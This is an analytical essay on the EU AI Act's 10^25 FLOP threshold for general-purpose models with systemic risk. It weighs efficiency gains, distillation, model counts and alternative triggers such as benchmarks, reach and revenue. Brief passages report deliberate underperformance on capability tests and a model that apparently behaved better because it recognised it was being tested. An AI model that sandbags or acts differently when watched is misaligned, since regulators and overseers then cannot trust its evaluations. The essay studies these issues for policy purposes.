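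Evidence published since then suggests that the second step, from loss to capability, weakened quite fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, published his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), after OpenAI had published its own. He compared both sets with an index that combines many tests into one capability score. The table gives some of the results, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. The two companies measure loss on different scales, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company.

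| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well after pre-training, yet o1 scored far higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. The main reason is reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and so can't be reflected in these measures of text prediction.

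These results are evidence against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the compute used for pre-training. They gave this advice mainly because scaling laws describe pre-training and because later training usually added only about 1% to the total. They knew that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, but they wanted regulators to allow for this when setting the threshold and testing models. Now that reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the compute, the AI Act's decision to count it looks better than their advice.

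Even the Act's broader count understates the gain in ability. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that all of DeepSeek-R1's later training used about 20% as much compute as its original training. On the illustrative curve above, 20% more compute would reduce the avoidable loss by less than 1%. A small addition to total compute can therefore come with a large gain in ability if the developer spends it on the right kind of training.

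Over longer periods, capability still rises as loss falls. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.279 and a capability score of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. It reports 0.237 and 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December 2026. But the gain in capability for a given drop in loss keeps changing. According to the same article, METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, while the rise in capability scores did not speed up as much.

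Training compute no longer rises steadily from one model to the next. Earlier GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much as their predecessors, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, from Epoch AI's estimates, that OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5. One reason was a shortage of chips, since a run of 10^27 FLOP might have occupied around half of OpenAI's stock for three months. The other was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers thought scaling had paused rather than ended, but a regulator who ranked the two models by pre-training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

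If compute is used only to select models for closer examination, ranking them in the wrong order does limited harm. The AI Office will examine two models that are both far above the threshold, whichever is stronger. The instability that Hooker worried about matters when it leaves a capable model below the threshold, which would most obviously happen if training became more efficient.

### What efficiency gains do to a fixed number

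Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. They improve the model's design and the training procedure, and they choose better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as part of this trend, so the usual name, algorithmic progress, is a little misleading.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) places models that took different tests on a common scale of capability. It then combines their scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

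For a model that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, three years at that rate give:

10^25 ÷ 6^3 = 10^25 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

A thousand H100s running at half their maximum speed could do this in a little over a day, and at $1.80 per chip per hour the computing time would cost less than $50,000. The total compute is also below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough marker for a general-purpose model. A developer could therefore match a model that the law would have presumed to pose systemic risk in 2023, and the new model would not reach even the lower tier on compute alone.

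The calculation assumes that efficiency improved sixfold in each of the three years, including 2026, which came after the study. It also assumes that small training runs benefit as much as large ones, but Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from frontier models, and some methods help mainly at large scale. Finally, the calculation treats two models as equal if they have the same overall score, although a small model may reason well and still know fewer facts than a large one. The figure of 5 × 10^22 therefore indicates only roughly how far the requirement may have fallen.

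Other estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, found a gain of about 3 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the training that follows pre-training. It fitted a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and found a gain of 16 to 60 times a year.

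| Gain per year | Compute needed after three years to match 10^25 FLOP | Chip-hours on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 210,000 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 26,000 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1,400 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 26 |

The last row is hard to believe, because it implies that a single chip could reproduce a leading 2023 model in about a day. The most efficient developers may have caught up at a rate of 60 over a short period, but they probably could not sustain it for three years. Even the slowest rate, though, cuts the requirement to less than a twentieth.

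Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual technical progress, not evasion, and that regulators can update the threshold. They are right, but at a sixfold gain a threshold loses most of its original meaning within a year or two, sooner than most legislatures act.

A better defence of the EU's threshold is that it is meant to identify models at the frontier. A model that matches GPT-4 is no longer at the frontier in December 2026, so the threshold isn't meant to cover it, however few FLOP its training took. Leading developers use the efficient methods too, and among developers with similar methods, the one with more compute will usually have the stronger model. Efficiency gains would make the threshold fail only if frontier models were trained with less compute than it specifies.

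This defence is less reassuring if the concern is a fixed level of danger. If a model from 2023 could have given real help with a biological weapon, an equally capable model could give the same help in 2026, and many more people could afford to train it. Society may have adapted by then, for example with better screening or stronger computer security, but cheaper training does not cause such changes.

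### More computation after training

Training compute is fixed once training ends, but a user can still get better results from the model by using more computation to run it. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or a user can have a model attempt the same task many times and keep the best result. If a model breaks into a test system on one attempt in twenty, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true chance would be lower, but an attacker who can recognise a success has good reason to keep trying.

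In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant notes that training compute was a good proxy for the cost of a given result until reasoning models arrived. The participant also concedes that the tasks models can do today cost very little to run. If a task that cheap could cause a catastrophe, the price of inference compute would do little to prevent it.

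The law can't account for inference compute by adding it to the training total, because a provider doesn't know before release how long its customers will run the model. Testing can account for it, and the Code of Practice has testers use extra computation where an attacker might. Much of a model's ability to use long reasoning well also comes from reinforcement learning, which the Act counts towards the total. Inference compute is therefore a strong objection to treating 10^25 as a measure of ability, but a weaker objection to using it to decide which models to test. For that purpose, the threshold fails only when a model below it becomes dangerous if run for long enough.

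### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can produce capable models that fall below a compute threshold, because a student's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. In generality tests by Burden and colleagues, a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B. By the short formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 119 trillion tokens to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold, more than seven times as many as Llama did. The DeepSeek model was therefore almost certainly below the threshold, while Llama was well above it.

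It is hard to tell how much of a student model's ability comes from its teacher. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference. Later developers can also save compute by copying proven methods, reading published research, training on the same specialised data or stealing secrets. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model sixfold each year, seven months of better methods alone would cut it almost threefold.

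The threshold can give some warning about a student model, because the teacher has to exist first. If the teacher was above the threshold, its provider has assessed its dangers, and governments and security teams have had some months to prepare before a student catches up. But the student still needs its own testing, because it can learn a skill from its teacher without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Its maker has none of the upper tier's duties unless the Commission designates the model.

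### Small models with one dangerous skill

A model trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses might help someone design a more harmful virus, even though it couldn't write ordinary text and its training used a small fraction of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little training compute could pose significant risks, and they rely partly on other rules to address them.

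Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help, because the upper tier covers only general-purpose models, and a model that can do only one thing isn't general-purpose however much compute is used to train it. Under the Commission's working test, the virus model would probably fall outside the chapter, as a weather model does. The objection therefore exposes a gap in the law that comes from the definition of a general-purpose model, not from the 10^25 threshold.

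By contrast, the chapter would cover a general-purpose model below the threshold that has one unusually dangerous skill, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on hacking. Such a model might do serious harm, but its total compute wouldn't indicate that. Even after testing, it might not count as a model with systemic risk, because the legal definition requires capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and it is unclear whether excelling at one dangerous skill is enough.

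### Danger that depends on behaviour and use

Two equally capable models can differ in how likely they are to misbehave, and models trained with more compute may even misbehave less. Anthropic used automated tests to check four models from the same period for behaviour that conflicts with what people want from them, and gave each a score, with lower being better. 机器之心 reports that the score improved as the underlying model grew: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test and may have behaved better for that reason.

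Four models from one company can't establish a general rule. A well-behaved model with strong hacking skills can also still do great harm if someone steals it and removes its safeguards. But the result shows why regulators shouldn't infer a model's conduct from its size. Heim and Koessler describe a similar uncertainty about accidents. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick, but people trust it with more important work. They know of no data showing which effect is larger.

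Harm also depends on factors outside the developer's control, such as how many attackers there are, how skilled they are, whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and whether hospitals and power companies can cope with a failure. A model that is dangerous one year may therefore be manageable in another. In the hiring example, a model trained with little compute could keep an applicant from getting a job if it marks down gaps in a CV and enough employers use it.

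No compute threshold can sort models by these differences, and Heim and Koessler don't want one to. They would base rules on discrimination mainly on how people use a system, and apply rules on copyright and privacy to every general-purpose model. They think most duties in AI law should not depend on training compute. The AI Act similarly has a separate category for high-risk uses and a lower tier for all model providers. Reach is harder to fit into this scheme. A fault in a very popular model can affect millions of people, and although capable models tend to attract more users, a cheap or free model may attract even more.

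### Frontier models that used less than expected

The objections so far concern models behind the frontier, or harms that have little to do with it. But in December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Outside estimates of their training compute had generally been too high.

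The figure is low compared with earlier forecasts. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Three years of such growth from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would give about 1.3 × 10^27, more than ten times Kaplan's limit. Anthropic also told the programmer Simon Willison in March 2025 that its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it said was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison 2025).

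Kaplan's explanation is that better methods have contributed more than compute to the growth in capability. If Epoch AI's sixfold rate held, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be equivalent to one of about 10^28 FLOP using the methods of late 2023. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need vast amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The Commission counts most of the compute used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning but leaves out failed experiments. A developer could therefore spend enormous sums on finding a better method and then train its best model with a modest total of counted compute.

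"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, another user points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having trained its largest models, Mythos and Fable, with more than 10^26 FLOP. Todd had noted earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Scale may therefore explain part of its jump in ability, but outsiders can't tell how much because Anthropic hasn't given figures for individual models.

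Anthropic's count may not match the EU's either. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. The EU also counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, which could raise the total.

Kaplan's limit of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the AI Act's threshold. A Claude model that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP would be below the American thresholds of 10^26 but at four times the EU's. His statement is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 now misses models at the frontier. It doesn't show that a threshold of 10^25 does, though "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or something much closer to the EU's threshold.

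### What remains of the case for a filter

Compute is still useful for deciding that a model should be examined. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has usually tried to build something powerful, and it should test the model whether or not it succeeded. Flagging a weak model costs money, but testing can reveal the mistake. Such mistakes will probably become more common, because cheaper chips will let more companies pass the threshold with models that are well behind the leading ones.

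Training compute also still gives early warning, because developers can estimate it before they train a model. None of the more accurate measures does this. Capability tests and risk estimates require a trained model, and pre-training loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a shared safety measure, can only be forecast until training is under way.

The case for treating models below the threshold as low-risk has become much weaker. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could reasonably say that a model trained with little compute was highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Since then reinforcement learning has produced large gains for little extra compute, and small models have learned from much larger ones. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 could be more capable than any model that existed three years earlier. Regulators cannot expect this progress to slow. Mowshowitz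 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Cheaper training also weakens two of the practical advantages of a compute threshold. A threshold spares small developers only while powerful models are expensive to train, and outsiders can spot a training run only while it needs an unusually large number of chips. backslashN worries that plans for international agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. The other user, in the reply that mentions Mythos and Fable, is less alarmed and guesses that even with 2026 methods, a model like Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. That would take 10,000 H100s roughly eight months, which would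 be hard to hide from the company that supplied the chips.

Leading developers also have a reason not to cut their training compute very far. A better method gets more from each FLOP, so a company that adopts it and keeps its spending constant will normally build a better model than one that uses it only to save money. Most frontier models will therefore probably stay above 10^25 FLOP for some time, even if they no longer need 10^26. Models just behind the frontier, from developers that learned from others and spent less, are the most likely to escape the filter, unless the Commission designates them.

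## Should the threshold be raised, lowered or replaced?

When negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, outsiders knew of one or perhaps two models above it. Epoch AI has since identified 33 from 12 developers. The newest models on its list date from around mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher.

### How many models are above the threshold?

Most of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as precise, usually because the developer published the number of parameters and training tokens. Where a developer published too little, Epoch AI often worked backwards from test scores, comparing the model with others whose training compute is known. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the model Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 ×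 10^24, and so wrongly placed it above the threshold. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out being above it.

In April, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that Epoch AI had found 12 models above the threshold, and in May its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30. New training runs can't explain the difference, because Epoch AI's list has 33 models above the threshold without any from 2026. The total depends on what one counts. Counting developers instead of models gives 12, accepting only precise estimates gives 9, and including every doubtful case gives 55.

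A legal count of models over the threshold would differ from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI generally treats all versions built on one training run as a single model, but it lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately. Its researchers think o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the Commission would treat all three as one. The Commission also counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, which could put other models over the threshold.

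Forecasts vary even more. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would be above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, projects 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and the length of training. They then assumed that each year's other models would be distributed below it in roughly the pattern seen since 2010.

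The middle forecast assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold every year. Since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the true number may well be near the bottom of the range. Progress was fast, and better methods made larger training runs less necessary, whereas Epoch AI's low scenario assumed that disappointing progress would discourage them.

### Two aims that pull in opposite directions

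Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If regulators want it to cover only the most advanced models, it has to rise as developers train larger ones. It has to fall if they want it to cover every model that can do certain dangerous things, because developers learn to produce the same abilities with less compute.

Erben and colleagues put the growth of training runs at four- to fivefold a year. The compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year, on Epoch AI's estimate. Starting from 10^25 in late 2023, three years of following the frontier would raise the threshold to:

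10^25 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP

Holding capability constant would instead lower the threshold to about 5 × 10^22, roughly 20,000 times less than the other figure. Neither figure would make a usable threshold today. The higher one exceeds every estimate on Epoch AI's list, the largest of which is 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. The lower one is below the Commission's rough marker for a general-purpose model, so all the models in the lower tier would move into the upper one. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, far more than the AI Office could examine.

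Erben and colleagues choose the first aim. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would cover many older models that nobody worries about any more. Applying the lower threshold only to models developed after a certain date would avoid this, but they think it would make the rules much more complicated. They also point out that society adapts to abilities that once seemed dangerous, which is a reason to let the threshold rise.

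A threshold that moves with the most advanced models fits the AI Act's definition, which compares each model with them. It fits the dangers that the upper tier is meant to address less well, because societies adapt to some of those dangers more slowly than to others.

### Would 10^26 catch the most advanced models?

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. The table applies several thresholds to the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a training compute figure.

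| Threshold | Models above it | Examples of models that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23, plus two almost exactly on it | |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 3 × 10^25 | 11, plus one almost exactly on it | GPT-4, Mistral Large 2 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 (a tenth of the largest run) | 6 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 10^26 | 2 | GPT-4.5 |

On these figures, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered two models in mid-2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for one of them, Claude Opus 4, speculative. A threshold between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 would have come much closer to the study's target of 10 to 20 models. Eight more models on the list, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, so the counts could be somewhat higher.

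The recommended threshold of 10^26 would have made more sense if training runs had kept growing four- or fivefold a year, because many models would soon have passed it. But Kaplan's disclosure means that it would miss Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. The Commission could still designate such models individually, and Erben and colleagues rely on that power to fill the gap. The Commission would, however, lose the early notice that is the best argument for using compute.

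Erben and colleagues described two developments that would undermine their approach. Developers might greatly improve existing models through further training that takes little compute, so that total training compute would no longer indicate much about a model's ability. Or methods might improve faster than training runs grow, in which case the threshold would need to be lower. They saw no sign of the first in 2025 and considered the second more pressing. As of December 2026, both have happened to some extent, so the case for 10^26 has weakened by the study's own reasoning. The researchers acknowledged that their advice might date quickly, and wrote that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

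France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The only European developer on Epoch AI's list is the French company Mistral, with two models at about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would put both below it. Raising it further to 10^26 would make no difference to those two models, but would also put most of the American models on the list below the threshold. The further increase would help a European company only if it planned a much larger training run, and the resulting model might well belong in the upper tier.

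### A threshold that moves, and a better way out

The Commission could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute, rather than choose a new number. Erben and colleagues discuss this option and its drawbacks. Developers would find it hard to plan, because a competitor's training run could change their legal position. A leading company could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. The threshold would also not adjust for better methods.

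Another weakness is that a single unusual training run can move the threshold for everybody. A tenth of Grok-3's estimated compute is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold high enough to exempt GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the stricter rules, although neither model had become less capable. The researchers suggest using the trend across several frontier models instead. That would stop one company from setting the threshold, but the trend has become less reliable.

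Erben and colleagues also recommend that the AI Office and outside experts review the threshold twice a year. They would consider how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. If the compute used in training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, it would roughly double between reviews, so each new threshold would need some margin. A training run takes two to six months, and a change partway through could take a developer by surprise. The researchers therefore want regulators to publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall.

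Changing the threshold twice a year would be ambitious under EU law. Article 97 of the AI Act gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object to a new threshold, and either can extend this by another three. With an extension, the new threshold could take effect just as the next review began. Reviewing the evidence every six months would still be worthwhile, even if the Commission changed the threshold less often.

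Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, support revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest the classification when they notify the Commission, but often nobody can test the model yet. A stronger right to contest might let a provider try again once it has test results for the finished model, and set a deadline for the Commission's answer.

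A right of rebuttal would solve much of the problem that a higher threshold is meant to solve. Older or weaker models could leave the upper tier, while the Commission would still hear about large training runs in advance. It is also better for a provider that knows its own model well to have to show that the model is unremarkable, because the threshold is too low, than for the AI Office to have to discover a dangerous model that nobody reported, because the threshold is too high. The Commission would still need some other trigger for models that never reach the threshold.

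### Measures that could replace or supplement compute

Other studies in the Joint Research Centre's collection examine capability tests, safety tests and the number of users. Erben and colleagues briefly consider the cost of training. Some US state laws already use the developer's revenue.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming | Once there is a trained model to test |
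| Safety benchmarks | How readily the model gives dangerous help or behaves harmfully | Once there is a trained model, and again after changes to its safeguards |
| Reach | How many people use the model directly | Some time after release |
| Training cost | Money spent on training the model | Roughly, before training starts |
| Revenue | The developer's income from all its business | After the end of the financial year |

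### Testing for capability

In *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining several existing tests, or benchmarks, into one score. They ran four benchmarks on 33 models: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA-diamond for hard science questions, MATH-level-5 for difficult mathematics and HumanEval for programming. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that best accounts for the differences between the models. The table applies the weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with each result as a fraction between 0 and 1.

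| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23. Subtracting a constant, 5.25, gives a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights.

The regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example. The next table compares some of their results with Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

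| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Test score | At or above GPT-4o's score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | No figure | Probably not | 3.11 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.99 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.49 | No |

The highest-scoring of the 33 models, o3-mini, would probably have fallen below the compute threshold. This is the best evidence for adding a capability test, because a compute threshold misses small, well-trained models like this one.

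The same experiment shows how such a test can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last, behind the much older Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages, and suggest for illustration that a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro should need no further tests. R1 scored 50% in their faulty run, so it would have skipped the remaining tests. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, and a regulator would presumably notice so odd a result, but could miss a slightly less obvious error.

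Developers can also produce low scores on purpose, by training a model to fail or by testing it in a way that doesn't show its full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the developer's reputation to discourage this, since customers look at the same tests. They also propose that the regulator repeat some tests and use its own result if it is higher. The reputation argument is good for a model on sale, but it doesn't apply to one the developer uses only internally.

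Benchmarks also become less useful as the best models approach the maximum score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the top three models were within one percentage point of the maximum, and they already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was no longer useful for comparing the best models. They recommend revising the tests and the reference model every six months. The regulator would then face the same choice as with compute. It could keep GPT-4o as the reference, which would hold the capability threshold constant but soon cover a great many models, or it could keep choosing newer references so that the threshold rose with the capability of the best models.

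A single score also hides narrow strengths. The combined score accounted for 69% of the variation in the test results, and none of the four benchmarks covers biological weapons or cyberattacks. The AI Office could use the score to identify generally strong models, but could easily miss a middling model with one dangerous skill.

### Testing for dangerous behaviour

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability tests, because a model well below the frontier can still be capable of helping with an attack and comply when asked to.

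The available tests are uneven. Those for hacking are fairly mature and cover skills such as writing phishing messages and attacking systems without human help, but tests for manipulation are at an early stage. In one, an AI model tries to persuade another to send it money, which may be a poor guide to how it would affect people. A survey that Vanschoren cites found 144 safety datasets, but many cover only a narrow topic, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. A broader set of tests called AILuminate covers 12 hazards, and many models fail it more than 10% of the time. A regulator that treated such a failure rate as proof of systemic risk would put many ordinary models in the upper tier.

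Because thorough safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren would first screen all models with cheaper tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that scored well on capability, raised concerns or were intended for sensitive uses would go on to detailed tests for cyberattacks and weapons. But a generally weak model with unusual hacking skills could go unflagged in the first screening and never be given the test that would reveal them. Including a short test for each of the main dangers in the first stage would be safer.

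A good safety test result is also weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model may pass only thanks to refusals that anyone with the weights could remove. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave the upper tier, and it shouldn't accept a good safety score either. Safety tests would therefore be more useful for adding models to the tier than for removing them.

### Counting users

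*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) considers a different kind of harm, which a model can cause without being especially capable. A chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias does little damage in one conversation, but it may shift public opinion if millions of people use it. The researchers think harm of this kind is almost certainly happening already, though reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

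Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Every company that offers the model to more than a certain number of people would report each month how many users had sent it more than a few requests. The AI Office would add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect that companies would have to report once they had thousands of users, and that reach would become relevant to a model's classification only at millions.

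In the hiring example, the AI company would see the Munich firm as a single API user, however many recruiters used the tool. The recruiters would count towards the total only if the Munich firm was large enough to report them itself. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who merely receive a decision based on a model's output, so the applicants would never count. If 400 recruiters used the tool to rank 200,000 applicants, the tool would add at most about 400 people to the model's reach. The exclusion is understandable, since almost everybody on the internet comes across AI output, but it leaves out some of the people with the most to lose.

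Public information can't replace these reports. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, and a survey wouldn't work because users often don't know which model they are using. But Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports. They would require the reports from any company that offers a model to users, including firms like the one in Munich, which the Act's chapter on models doesn't bind.

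The law requires the Commission to consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But the definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a popular model without such capabilities doesn't clearly qualify.

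The upper tier's duties also do little to address bias. Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't make its answers less slanted, and none of the four risks that the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess is specifically about bias. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger based on reach could dilute the focus on the most capable models. Requiring bias tests and publication of the results would make more sense for widely used models than imposing all the upper tier's duties. Reach is better suited to deciding which models already in the tier the AI Office should examine first.

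### Looking at the developer's money

A threshold in euros would be easier for the public to understand than one in FLOP. Erben and colleagues consider a cost threshold feasible but see little advantage in it. They equate 10^25 FLOP with about $7 million, but the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold each year. After three years, $7 million would pay for about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have risen in FLOP terms without anyone deciding to raise it.

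It is also unclear which costs to include, since salaries and failed experiments could push the figure far above the price of the chips. One reason to include experiments is that a developer may now spend far more on discovering an efficient method than on the final training run. But experiments usually benefit several models, so a company could assign their cost to whichever model suited it.

Revenue is easier to check because companies already have to report it. It shows whether a developer can afford lawyers and safety testers, but very little about its models. A young company with billions from investors and no product yet could train a frontier model, while a supermarket chain with high revenue might train only a small one. Röttger and colleagues reject revenue and staff numbers as criteria for deciding which companies should report users, because small companies can serve many people.

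These measures are better for deciding how much paperwork a company can handle than for deciding which models are dangerous. A revenue test could excuse a small company from some duties, but a small company with a frontier model should still have to meet the duties that protect everyone else, such as securing the model's weights. Making revenue the main trigger would also require new legislation, because Article 51 classifies models, not companies.

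### What the Commission has done about its duty to update

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms would normally be a reason to lower the threshold, since developers need less compute, while more efficient hardware would be a reason to raise it, since they can afford more. The Commission has no deadline and makes the first judgement about what is necessary.

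The Commission has had the threshold on its agenda since at least the summer of 2025. In July, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans at a meeting on 18 September and that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. The Joint Research Centre (2025) announced its collection of studies in October and expected them to inform further work under the Act.

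In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report on an internal note. The Commission "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, though it was uncertain whether that ruled them out for 2026. It thus seemed readier to reconsider the threshold than to add other triggers. Until it adds some, developers of highly capable models below the threshold don't have to report them.

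By April the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the existing one within months. On 16 November the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations and companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. All three are relevant to the threshold, but no amendment appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations still applies.

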